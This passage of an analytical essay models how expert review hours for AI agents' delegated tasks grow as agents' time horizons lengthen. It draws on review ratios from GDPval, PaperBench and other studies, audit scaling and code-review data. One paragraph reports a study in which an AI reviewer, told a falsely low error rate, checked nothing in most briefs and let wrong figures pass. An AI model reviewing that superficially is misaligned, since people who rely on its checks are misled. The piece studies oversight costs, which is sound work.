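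Context could explain even more of the gap than impossible tasks do. OpenAI's time estimates may be for researchers who know the code, while METR's are for newcomers. If so, Naam's data and METR's could both be roughly right. Dividing the 28-hour horizon by 5 to 18 to adjust for this gives 1.6 to 5.7 hours, a range that includes the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. At 80% success, the same adjustment gives 19 to 68 minutes, and the low end is close to the 16 minutes calculated from the bands. The ratios of 5 to 18 come from a small set of software fixes, so the close match may be partly luck.

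If so, the worked case can mislead a company that measured its review ratio against its own engineers' time. Those engineers would need only 2 to 8 hours for the 40-hour task, so reviewing it would take half an hour to 2 hours instead of 10.

### Projecting the median and the longest tenth

A forecast can avoid this problem by taking current task lengths from the company's own records and using the horizon only for its growth. A constant gap between test tasks and real ones then doesn't affect the result. If the gap widens, delegated tasks will grow more slowly than the horizon.

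1. Draw a random sample of the tasks people delegated in a recent month and sent to an expert for review, including those where the agent failed. Two hundred is a reasonable number, since the longest tenth is then 20 tasks.
2. Estimate how long one of the company's own engineers would have needed for each. Whoever does this should not see the agent's running time, and a second person should repeat some of the estimates.
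3. Sort the tasks by length. Record the median and the average of the longest tenth.
4. Do the same for a month at least half a year earlier, using the same kinds of work.
5. For the median and the longest tenth separately, divide the number of doublings between the two months by the number of doublings in the horizon. Call the result the pass-through, c.

The projected length t months from now is

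length(t) = length now × 2^(c × t/D)

A pass-through of 1 means that delegated tasks grow as fast as the horizon, and 0 means that they don't grow. A company without older records has to assume a value. OpenAI's bands can help it choose one, although the calculation is fragile. With a 4-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown 3.4-fold between March and October. The internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which gives a pass-through of 0.8, and the internal 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, which gives 0.2. So people who delegate only what they expect to succeed might lengthen their tasks slowly, while those who accept frequent failures could lengthen theirs almost as fast as the horizon grows.

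For example, a company might delegate ten tasks a week, of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 40 hours, the longest being the billing module. The horizon then grows eightfold, from 40 to 320 hours, by December 2027 if it doubles every 4 months or by September 2028 if it doubles every 7. Meanwhile, the nine shorter tasks double in length. The median therefore doubles once while the horizon doubles three times, a pass-through of one third. The longest task grows eightfold with the horizon, to 320 hours. Review takes a quarter of the task length, as in the worked case.

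| | Task length now | Task length later | Review now | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median task | 2 hours | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Longest tenth | 40 hours | 320 hours | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| Average task | 6.2 hours | 36.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 9.1 hours |
| All ten tasks | 62 hours | 364 hours | 15.5 hours | 91 hours |

The typical review goes from half an hour to an hour, which most reviewers would hardly notice. But the weekly total rises almost sixfold, from about half of one expert's week to more than two experts' full-time work. The longest task accounts for 88% of it. A manager would expect 31 hours of review a week based on the median alone, or 800 by assuming that every task was as long as the horizon.

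The total is therefore very sensitive to the pass-through of the longest tenth. If the longest task grew fourfold, to 160 hours, instead of eightfold, the weekly total would be 51 hours. The longest tenth also has the fewest tasks and the least reliable time estimates in the sample. Adding more long tasks from other months is worthwhile, as long as they count only towards the average for the longest tenth.

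The scaling exponent b also matters most for the longest tasks. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the review time for a 4-hour task only from 1 hour to 1.3, but cuts the review time for the 320-hour task from 80 hours to 12. If b isn't 1, the company should calculate review hours for each task and then average them, because applying the formula to the average task length gives a different answer.

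Changes in what experts review can also distort the median. If the company stopped reviewing its four shortest tasks today, the median reviewed task would rise from 2 hours to 3.5, while weekly review time would fall from 15.5 hours to 14.75. The two samples should therefore follow the same rule about which tasks go to an expert.

With a pass-through of one third, the length of the median delegated task doubles once for every three doublings of the horizon. The median would then grow from 2 hours to 16 hours by December 2029 if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and to 6.6 hours if it doubles every 7 months. The projection for the longest tenth of tasks needs a ceiling as well as a growth rate, because a company whose largest project takes 2,000 hours can't delegate a 20,480-hour task.

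## Setting the ratio of review time to task time

Once a company knows how long its delegated tasks are, it still needs a review ratio. The worked case uses 0.25, which comes mainly from two averages in a 2025 OpenAI paper. There is much less evidence for this ratio than for the doubling time.

### What counts as review

Review starts when the expert opens the task and ends when they record a verdict. For the billing module, this might mean an hour on the specification, an hour learning how the existing invoices work, five hours reading the new code, two hours running it and an hour writing up the decision. The total is 10 hours, a ratio of 0.25. If the expert then spends 6 hours correcting how the module rounds tax, those hours count as repair rather than review, and including them would raise the ratio to 0.4.

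The ratio has to exclude repair time, which depends on how often the agent fails. If repair were included, the ratio would fall as agents improved, even if experts read and tested the work exactly as before. The boundary between review and repair is unclear when a reviewer finds a wrong total and starts looking for the cause. A workable rule is to count confirming the error as review and tracing the faulty line as repair. Test runs count as review time only while the expert is watching them.

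Few published studies compare review time with task time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports how long experts took on professional tasks with AI help, but that total includes prompting, waiting for output and correcting it as well as reviewing it. Dividing the total by the time the tasks take without AI would show how much time AI saves rather than how much review a task needs.

Studies of pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval, often report elapsed time rather than the hours reviewers worked. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests at one company took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that agents' changes merged in a median of 0.03 hours, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Neither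 result can be read as review time, because a pull request can wait a day for a ten-minute review, and one that merges in two minutes may have had no review at all.

Ranking review activities by time doesn't give hours either, because an activity ranked sixth could take two minutes or an hour. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they took. Writing feedback fell from an average rank of 5.3 for human code to 6.1 for AI code, so it took less time relative to the other activities.

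### The two averages in OpenAI's GDPval paper

GDPval is a set of tasks from 44 occupations, based on professionals' real work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used it to estimate how much time experts could save by letting a model try first. The 220 tasks they released publicly took an average of 404 minutes to complete and 109 minutes to review. The ratio is therefore 0.27 at an anchor length of 6.7 hours. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the same ratio.

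OpenAI asked the experts who submitted the tasks how long the work takes in real life, and other experts in the same occupation checked and corrected their answers. For review time, it used software that logged how long graders spent. The average review time covers only the first time each expert graded a given task, so it includes the time they spent learning the context.

The logged time may differ from the time needed to review one piece of work, though. Graders ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables side by side. Reading several takes longer than reading one, but comparing them makes mistakes easier to spot, which saves time. Graders also received a precise request with all its reference files, whereas someone reviewing the billing module would have to find out about the large customer's special contract on their own.

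The completion time is uncertain too. A summary table in the same paper lists an average length of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours for the 220 tasks. The table may average several experts' estimates, while the 404-minute figure comes from the corrected self-reports. Dividing 109 minutes by 9.5 hours instead of 404 minutes lowers the ratio to 0.19.

Both versions divide one average by another, which gives long tasks more weight than averaging each task's ratio would. Suppose a 2-hour task takes 1 hour to review and a 10-hour task takes 2 hours. The average of their separate ratios is 0.35, but together they take 3 hours of review for 12 hours of work, a ratio of 0.25, which is the figure a manager needs to budget total hours.

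The worked case keeps a ratio of 0.25 for a 7-hour task, which is a round assumption. The 40-hour module would then need 10 hours of review, compared with 10.8 hours at a ratio of 0.27 and 7.7 at 0.19. The ratio also limits how much time better agents can save. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the speed-up on GDPval tasks can't exceed about 3.7 times, even with a model that answers instantly and is always right.

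### Other reviews, from minutes to days

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild the experiments of published machine-learning papers from scratch. To compare the cost of human and AI graders, they assumed that an expert takes 12 hours to grade one attempt, although grading took tens of hours in their early trials. Machine-learning PhDs and PhD students who attempted the same work spent up to 48 hours per paper. The ratio of review time to task time is therefore 0.25, or about 0.4 if grading takes 20 hours. It could be higher still, because the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

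The grading standard was strict, with an average of 416 rubric items to mark per paper, so 12 hours leaves less than two minutes for each. Each rubric had taken weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors, and a reviewer who first had to work out what to check would need much longer than 12 hours. The human attempts were incomplete, and the best scored 41% on average. A full replication would take longer to do and probably longer to grade.

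The ratio is far lower for the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The projects in the first round of testing had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators, who were asked to spend at most 20 minutes, took 11.4 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The ratio is 0.007, or 0.02 counting the time of all three evaluators who judged each project.

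Most of these decisions must have been easy. No agent passed more than 2.5% of the projects, and many failures were obvious, such as a corrupt file or a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest longer evaluations as one remedy.

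Research papers take much longer to produce than to review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled the questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors had spent months on these questions, and grading the agents' papers in depth took days. If "months" means 500 hours and "days" means 16 to 40, the ratio of review time to task time is between 0.03 and 0.08. The graders already knew the subject well and both of the agents' papers were clear rejections, so other experts reviewing better work would probably need longer.

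Ordinary peer review is less thorough. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. In *FactReview* (2026), a test of an AI reviewing tool, graduate students took 95.6 minutes to review a paper without either of the two AI tools being tested. If the paper took 500 hours to produce, the ratio would be 0.003.

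Maintainers' reviews of AI-written code should be the closest match to the billing module, but the most relevant study gives no ratio. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but METR published only their decisions, not the times. Even with those times, the ratio would cover only very short tasks, because the human-written fixes for the same issues changed only about 17 lines on average.

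A company that knows how many lines its engineers inspect per hour can make its own estimate. If they inspect 200 lines an hour and the module has 2,000 lines, reading it takes 10 hours, which is a ratio of 0.25 for a 40-hour task. If the agent used 4,000 lines to do the same job, the ratio would be 0.5. Running the code and writing the verdict would raise both ratios.

| Work under review | Task length | Review time | Ratio | Standard of review |
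|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.27 | Blind ranking of two or more deliverables |
| Replications of research (Starace and colleagues) | 48 hours | 12 hours, assumed | 0.25 | Rubric with hundreds of items |
| Freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | 28.9 hours | 0.19 hours | 0.007 | Whether a reasonable client would accept it |
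| AI-written research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | 500 hours, assumed | 16 to 40 hours, assumed | 0.03 to 0.08 | In-depth grading by experts on the same question |
| Research papers (*FactReview*) | 500 hours, assumed | 1.6 hours | 0.003 | Peer review by graduate students |
| Small software fixes (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | Whether a maintainer would merge it |

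The ratios differ about fortyfold, even without the rows that assume a task length. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the standard of review, although the kind and length of the work also vary. The two highest ratios are both close to 0.25, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both papers come from OpenAI and the 12 hours in one of them is an assumption.

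### Easy checks and shallow ones

A low ratio may mean that the work was easy to check or that the expert barely checked it. Counting unreviewed tasks as zero also lowers the average. Among the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review, AI alone reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing 16%. If human review took a quarter of the task length for that 16% and the rest counted as zero, the average ratio would be 0.04. A company should leave unreviewed tasks out of the ratio and account for them in the sampled share, s.

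When an expert does review the work, the question is how many errors they find in the time they spend. Lijo treats review as a search. If the work contains a serious error, the chance of finding it within R hours is

1 − e^(−R/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find the error. If κ is 4 hours, a 2-hour review finds it 39% of the time, a 4-hour review 63% and a 10-hour review 92%.

Another hour of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than an hour of expected loss. Let q be the chance that the work contains a serious error, and L the extra hours lost if the error gets through instead of being caught. The best review time is then

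R = κ × ln(q × L/κ)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that half of all billing modules contain a serious error and that each missed error costs 100 hours. With κ at 4 hours, the best review takes 10.1 hours, close to the worked case. It catches 92% of the errors, so 4% of all modules go into use with one.

If only 5% of modules contained an error, the best review would take 0.9 hours, a ratio of 0.02. It would catch only a fifth of the errors, but 4% of modules would go into use with one. If the expert believes the share is 5% when it is actually 50%, the review again takes 0.9 hours, but 40% of modules go into use with a serious error. The ratio is 0.02 in both cases, so only the number of missed errors reveals that the second review is far too short.

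These formulas assume that each task has at most one serious error and that the search for it is never complete. The best review time changes under other assumptions about the search, but Lijo shows that trusting the agent too much never leads to longer reviews or fewer missed errors.

Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures. It caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs passed review with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no errors got through. The experiment used one AI model whose instructions listed prices for errors and lookups, so it is only suggestive about human experts.

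Reviewers can also find more issues in less time. Students using the FactReview tool found 9.4 known issues per paper in 24.8 minutes, and those using OpenAI's Codex agent found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. Students with neither tool found 5.6 in 95.6 minutes. These times include reading the AI reports and checking the evidence, but not generating the reports.

If a reviewer uses AI to find problems, review time includes the time spent assessing the AI's criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of research papers, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that rate, assessing 30 criticisms would take almost 5 hours.

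A ratio measured on poor work may be too low for good work. The experts who reviewed AI-written papers for *FARS* (2026) could inspect the code, logs and raw results. Their confidence averaged 4.3 out of 5 when they gave a paper the lowest rating, but 3.5 when they gave it the highest rating any paper received. Confidence doesn't measure time, but good papers may take longer to review because a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw but has to check everything that matters before accepting it.

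Suppose rejecting a 7-hour piece of work takes 20 minutes and accepting one takes 3 hours. If reviewers accept a quarter of the work, the average review takes 1 hour and the ratio is 0.14. If agents improve and reviewers accept half, the ratio rises to 0.24, even though the reviewers are no more careful than before.

### How to measure the ratio

A company can measure its own ratio and error-detection rate together.

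1. Choose a narrow range of task lengths, such as 4 to 12 hours, and take the next 30 or more tasks in it that come up for review. Their average length is the anchor length.
2. Have an engineer who won't review the work estimate each task length, in the same way as for the sample of delegated tasks. They should do this before the review, so that the review time doesn't influence the estimate.
3. Time each review from opening the task to recording the verdict, leaving out breaks. Log repair separately, and note whether the reviewer used AI.
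4. Plant known errors in about 20 further pieces of work, copying mistakes that agents have really made. Reviewers should know that some work contains planted errors, but not which. Someone has to remove any they miss before the work goes into use.
5. Mix in some work that is known to be good, to see how often reviewers reject it. METR did this with human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them.
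6. Report the median ratio, the average ratio of the slowest tenth, total review hours divided by total task hours, and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

With 7-hour tasks and a ratio of 0.25, the first 30 reviews and the 20 with planted errors would take about 88 expert hours. The ratio should exclude the review times from step 4, because a reviewer who finds a planted error may stop early.

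The measured detection rate will probably be too high, because planted errors can be easier to find than real ones and reviewers may be more alert than usual. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that repeated another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 86% even if reviewers caught them all.

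Suppose experts review 30 tasks of 7 hours each, and 20 of the reviews take 1 hour, 7 take 2 hours and 3 take 8 hours. The median ratio is 0.14, but the total is 58 hours of review for 210 hours of work, or 0.28. A manager who budgeted with the median would set aside about half the hours needed. The slowest tenth of reviews have a ratio of 1.1, so an expert could have done those three tasks faster than reviewing them.

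We can also use the detection rate to estimate how far the ratio would have to rise to meet a stricter standard. If reviews of 1.75 hours catch 60% of the planted errors, Lijo's search formula gives a κ of 1.9 hours. Catching 90% would take 4.4 hours per review, which would raise the ratio for a 7-hour task from 0.25 to 0.63.

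## Projecting review hours to the end of 2029

Substituting the projected task length into the review formula gives review hours as a function of time:

R(t) = R0 × 2^(b × t/D)

R0, the review time at the start, is r × A × (T0/A)^b, or 10 hours in the worked case. Review hours double every D/b months, where D is the horizon's doubling time in months. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, review hours double every 8 months at b = 0.5, every 4 at b = 1 and every 3.3 at b = 1.2. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, review hours double every 14, 7 and 5.8 months for the same values of b.

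The review ratio does not affect D/b, the doubling time of review hours. Halving the ratio halves the hours each review takes, but at b = 1 and D = 4 months, reviews are back to their earlier length after four months. A lower exponent slows growth throughout. Over three years with D = 4 months, review hours grow 23-fold at b = 0.5, 512-fold at b = 1 and almost 1,800-fold at b = 1.2.

If delegated tasks grow more slowly than the horizon, review hours double every D/(b × c) months, where c is the pass-through. With b = 1, D = 4 months and the earlier example's pass-through of one third, review hours double once a year. The median review in that example would grow from half an hour to 4 hours by December 2029.

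### The worked case, year by year

The table shows the expert hours needed to review one task whose length equals the 50% horizon, with a review ratio of 0.25 at 7 hours.

| Doubling time | Hours | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 | Dec 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Task length | 40 | 131 | 431 | 1,413 |
| | Review, b = 0.5 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 14 | 25 |
| | Review, b = 1 | 10 | 33 | 108 | 353 |
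| | Review, b = 1.2 | 14 | 59 | 245 | 1,020 |
| 4 months | Task length | 40 | 320 | 2,560 | 20,480 |
| | Review, b = 0.5 | 4.2 | 12 | 33 | 95 |
| | Review, b = 1 | 10 | 80 | 640 | 5,120 |
| | Review, b = 1.2 | 14 | 172 | 2,080 | 25,300 |
| 3.6 months | Task length | 40 | 403 | 4,064 | 40,960 |
| | Review, b = 1 | 10 | 101 | 1,016 | 10,240 |

At b = 1, shortening the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 4 makes the December 2029 review about 14 times as long. The exponent b matters even more, since raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 makes that review 41 times as long with a 7-month doubling time and 267 times as long with a 4-month one. The 3.6-month rows are a check that assumes faster growth, using the doubling time Faisal reports.

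People who delegate only tasks at the 80% horizon, which is about a fifth as long, can divide the hours in the b = 1 rows by five. This lowers the largest 4-month figure in those rows from 5,120 hours to 1,024.

### Arguments for each exponent

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes the clearest argument for b = 1. It treats a task as a series of decisions, so a task twice as large has twice as many decisions and produces twice as much output. Any meaningful check has to look at some fraction of that output, and if the fraction stays the same, review time doubles too. A more trustworthy agent lets the expert inspect a smaller fraction, which lowers the ratio but leaves the exponent at 1. The expert can only learn how far to trust the agent by checking its work.

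Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found exponents between 0.999 and 1.004 for total human effort, which includes specifying the work and correcting errors. These results are not independent evidence that b = 1, because the simulation assigns the same amount of checking effort to every decision. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes linear growth.

In a record of review hours over time, a falling ratio can look like a low exponent. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon doubles every 4 months, but the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.125 by December 2029 because agents have become more trustworthy. Review time then doubles eight times instead of nine, reaching 2,560 hours. Someone who compared only the first and last reviews would infer an exponent of 0.89.

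For b to be below 1, experts must inspect a shrinking fraction of the work. Automated tests and formal proofs are the most promising way to do this. The company with the new billing module could run last year's invoices through it and compare the totals, which would take an expert about as long for 20,000 lines of code as for 2,000. But this would find only the errors that last year's invoices trigger. A good summary could also help, since one design decision often determines hundreds of smaller ones, though the expert would still have to check that the code follows the summary.

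Liang's model allows human effort only to grow proportionally or stay constant, so it rules out a lasting exponent of 0.5. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. Hierarchical tasks, where one decision resolves many others, could have an exponent between 0 and 1.

Interactions between parts could push b above 1. Suppose the 40-hour module has 5 parts that each take 1.8 hours to review, and checking each of the 10 pairs for conflicts takes another 6 minutes, for a total of 10 hours. A 320-hour system with 40 such parts has 780 pairs and takes 150 hours to review, so the exponent between these two lengths is 1.3. The exponent rises towards 2 as the system grows.

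Modular design can prevent this. If each part connects to only four others, the 320-hour system has 80 connections to check and the review takes 80 hours, eight times as long as for the module. So limiting the connections brings the exponent back to 1. The exponent falls below 1 only if the expert can also skip some parts, perhaps because they are copies of code that someone has already reviewed.

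Review time could grow faster than task length if longer tasks are also more novel and more consequential. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that evaluation time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what happens if the work is wrong. It also warns that more capable models may produce more interconnected material, some of it outside the researcher's field.

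Coordination among reviewers is another reason for a higher exponent, but its effect depends on the deadline. At b = 1 and a 4-month doubling time, a company that wants a verdict within a month needs 4 reviewers in December 2028 and 32 a year later. The number of pairs of reviewers rises from 6 to 496. If each pair needs 2 hours of coordination, this adds 2% to the hours for the first review and 19% to the hours for the second. Liang shows that total effort stays proportional to the work if the team grows only with the square root of the work. In this example, 11 reviewers would take about three months to do the second review, and coordination would again add 2%.

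### What audits suggest

Auditors also check other people's work, and French law set a normal range of audit hours for each band of company size. Size is the sum of the company's balance sheet total, operating revenue and financial income. The range rises from 20 to 35 hours for companies of up to 2 million francs to 300 to 700 hours for those between 300 and 800 million. Piot (2004), in *Effort d’audit et taille de l’entreprise*, fitted a power law to these ranges with an exponent of 0.465, so auditing a company ten times as large takes about three times as long.

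Piot explains this partly by sampling. Above about 5,000 records, the number an auditor has to check depends on the required confidence and the expected risk, and hardly on the total. Larger companies also tend to have better internal controls, and every audit includes some fixed hours for getting started.

Sampling works much less well for a billing module. Purchase invoices are much alike, but the code that calculates tax does something different from the code that issues refunds, so an expert who checks one learns little about the other. Internal controls have a closer equivalent in automated tests, provided that the expert has reason to trust the tests. If the agent wrote them and misunderstood the specification, the tests may contain the same error as the code.

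Fixed hours still apply, since the expert has to read the specification and learn the existing system, but they matter less as tasks get longer. The French scale seems to show this, as its exponent rises from about 0.32 across the four smallest bands to about 0.60 across the four largest, calculated from the midpoints of the bands.

This makes it risky to measure b on short tasks. Suppose reviewing a 7-hour task takes 1 hour of preparation and 0.75 hours of checking, and only the checking grows, in proportion to task length. A 40-hour task then needs 5.3 hours of review. A company that measured both would calculate b as 0.63 and project 276 hours of review for a 20,480-hour task. The correct figure would be about 2,195 hours, because almost all the review time for a task that long is checking.

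The French scale is also a rule about how long audits should take. Piot also examined 92 small and medium-sized companies and found economies of scale in the hours auditors actually worked. But the French scale raised those hours, independently of company size, so the hours worked are not entirely separate evidence from the scale. The scale excludes listed companies, financial companies and any company above 800 million francs.

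Company size in francs isn't the same as task length either. The closest equivalent would be the hours people spent preparing the accounts. If those hours grow with size to the power of 0.8, an exponent of 0.465 relative to size becomes 0.58 relative to preparation hours.

Audit hours also depend on the client's complexity and risk as well as its size, according to earlier findings cited in *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours*, a study of 75 audits of publicly held companies. If larger companies are also more complex, a fit to size alone includes some of the effect of complexity. Such a fit would apply to AI work only if complexity rose with task length in a similar way.

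Experience seems to affect the ratio more than the exponent. Dekeyser, Gaeremynck and Willekens (2019), in *Evidence of Industry Scale Effects on Audit Hours, Billing Rates, and Pricing*, analysed 895 audits by one large firm in Belgium in 2000. Offices with more clients in an industry needed fewer hours per audit, with no sign of lower quality. Experts who review many billing modules may likewise get faster at modules of every size.

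### What code reviews suggest

Code review is closer to the work that agents do, but most of the data don't measure b. *DeputyDev* (2025) found almost no correlation between the number of lines changed and the time taken to review them. The correlations were 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in three groups of pull requests. These figures don't show that b is close to zero, because average review time could rise in proportion to size even if individual reviews vary so much that the correlation is tiny.

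Waiting time distorts the exponent as well as the review ratio. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) separates the delay before the first feedback, the duration until the review ends and the speed in lines per hour. Only the speed is close to the measure needed to project expert hours. Suppose a small change takes 0.2 hours to review, one ten times as large takes 2 hours, and both wait 20 hours in a queue. The true exponent is 1, but estimating it from the elapsed times of 20.2 and 22 hours gives 0.04.

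This may be one reason earlier studies disagree. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites research on GitHub, the Linux kernel and a Shopify project that linked larger changes to longer reviews, but also a study of 97,463 pull requests that could not establish that more lines meant a longer wait. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes that small changes generally take less time, which supports a positive exponent but doesn't give its size.

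Programmers' accounts suggest that large changes are disproportionately hard to review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a statement from a guide for Chromium browser contributors that review time "often increases exponentially with patch size". It also quotes an engineer who could not review more than 50 changed lines well. If review time literally grew exponentially, it would eventually exceed any power law with a fixed exponent, but the guide offers this as a rule of thumb.

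The same survey cites evidence that reviews are more effective on smaller changes. If reviewers read large changes less carefully, their hours will grow more slowly with size, but they will miss more errors. The measured exponent would then be too low for a company that wants the same standard at every length. A fair measurement would compare the hours reviewers need to catch the same share of planted errors at each length.

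AI assistance could raise the exponent even if it makes every review shorter. For example, if it cut the review of a 7-hour task by half, from 1.75 hours to 0.875, and the review of a 40-hour task by a fifth, from 10 hours to 8, the exponent would rise from 1 to 1.27. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that reviews by GitHub's Copilot were associated with faster merging of average-sized changes, but this advantage shrank as changes got larger. The study measured time to merge, so it is only indirect evidence about expert hours.

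Comparing review ratios from different studies is an unreliable way to estimate b, because the result depends on how strictly each study's evaluators reviewed the work. GDPval's professional tasks and PaperBench's replications imply an exponent of 0.96. The exponent becomes negative if the replications are replaced with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators applied a much looser standard.

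The evidence leaves b very uncertain. The low case of 0.5 is close to Piot's 0.465, though audits differ from AI work in important ways. An exponent of 1 is a reasonable middle case because it follows from inspecting a constant fraction of the work. The high case of 1.2 represents the possibility that interactions make review grow moderately faster than the work, but no dataset supports that specific value.

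A company can estimate its own exponent by measuring average review time at two task lengths:

b = ln(R2/R1) / ln(T2/T1)

The result needs to be precise. If the task lengths are 7 and 40 hours, a 20% error in the average review time for 40-hour tasks changes b by 0.1, which changes the projected review time for a 20,480-hour task by a factor of 2.3.

### Why the anchor length matters

The anchor length cancels out only at b = 1. At b = 0.5, a 40-hour task needs 4.2 hours of review if the ratio of 0.25 comes from 7-hour tasks, but 10 hours if it comes from 40-hour tasks.

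This 2.4-fold difference lasts throughout the projection. In December 2029, with a 4-month doubling time, the review takes 95 hours with the 7-hour anchor and 226 hours with the 40-hour anchor. At b = 1.2, the longer anchor instead lowers the result from 25,300 hours to 17,800.

A company should therefore record the task length with every ratio, and measure the ratio on tasks as close as possible to the ones it wants to project. If it finds a ratio of 0.25 at both 7 and 40 hours under the same review standard, the exponent between those lengths is 1.

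### Longer tasks mean fewer reviews

Each review gets longer as agents take on longer tasks, but a fixed amount of work then contains fewer tasks. If W is the total length of all the delegated work, there are W/T tasks, and total review time is

r × W × (T/A)^(b − 1)

Consider 20,480 hours of work, about ten work-years, divided into tasks of different lengths:

| Task length | Number of tasks | Total review, b = 0.5 | Total review, b = 1 | Total review, b = 1.2 |
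|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 512 | 2,140 hours | 5,120 hours | 7,260 hours |
| 320 hours | 64 | 757 hours | 5,120 hours | 11,000 hours |
| 2,560 hours | 8 | 268 hours | 5,120 hours | 16,700 hours |
| 20,480 hours | 1 | 95 hours | 5,120 hours | 25,300 hours |

At b = 1, the total review time is the same however the work is divided. For example, a company could replace 512 reviews of 10 hours each with a single review of 5,120 hours. At b = 0.5, the same shift to longer tasks cuts the total by more than 95%, even though each review takes much longer. At b = 1.2, it more than triples the total.

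These savings are available only if the longer task is one connected piece of work. People may also delegate more work as agents become able to do more. At b = 1, total review hours rise in proportion to the work delegated, so a company that delegates twice as much needs twice the expert time, regardless of task length.

### Where the projection leaves the data

Even the first column of the main table lies beyond most of the measurements. METR's older series ends with a model released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues put that model's horizon at 17.4 hours, which is above the 16 hours that METR considered reliable. A task of 20,480 hours is more than 2,900 times as long as the 7-hour anchor for the review ratio.

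Horizon projections have been wrong over much shorter periods. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to leading models released before late February 2025 and compared it with the next eight, released through April 2026. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If b = 1, a company that had used this trend to budget for reviewing tasks at the horizon would typically have set aside less than a third of the hours it needed.

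The tasks projected for December 2027 would take one person about three weeks (131 hours) or two months (320 hours), and companies already have projects of both sizes on which to test an expert's review. By December 2029, a single task in the 4-month case would take ten work-years. A company could test the formula on finished human projects of that size, but few would be similar enough to compare.

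The extreme exponents also imply practices that few companies would accept for tasks that long. If a 40-hour module has 2,000 lines of code, a 20,480-hour system has about a million. At b = 0.5, the review takes 95 hours, and an expert who inspected 200 lines an hour for all of that time would read less than 2% of the code. The company would have to rely on tests or other evidence for the rest.

At b = 1.2, review takes longer than the task itself once the task exceeds about 7,200 hours. The horizon reaches that length around June 2029 if it doubles every 4 months. Most companies would do the work themselves, split it up or accept a less thorough check rather than pay for such a review.

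### Reviews longer than a work-year

The 5,120-hour review at b = 1 would take one expert more than two and a half years, so a review started in December 2029 would finish in mid-2032. If the horizon were still doubling every 4 months, agents could by then do tasks about 200 times as long, and the company would probably have replaced the system under review.

With 32 people, the same review would take about a month, not counting coordination. Each person would see only about 1/32 of the work, so someone would have to check that their findings fit together. This would be more like auditing a large company than reading a colleague's code, because it would need a plan, separate teams and a lead reviewer who relies on other people's reports.

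The company could also review the work in stages as the agent completes it. With 64 stages of 320 hours each, every review takes 80 hours at b = 1, and the total is still 5,120. An expert could catch a mistaken assumption about tax in the first stage, before the other 63 build on it. At b = 1.2, stages would cut the total from 25,300 hours to 11,000. At b = 0.5, they would raise it from 95 hours to 757, but the extra time might still be worth spending to avoid discovering a basic mistake after ten work-years of output.

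## Accounting for failed attempts and repeated review

The review hours projected so far cover a single attempt. If the expert rejects the billing module, the agent has to try again or a person has to take over, and either one adds hours.

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, the hours per accepted task are R/p, which is 2R at the 50% horizon and 1.25R at the 80% horizon.

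Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change these averages. With at most two attempts each, 100 modules would take 150 reviews and produce 75 accepted modules, which is still two reviews per accepted module.

### Why a second attempt often fails too

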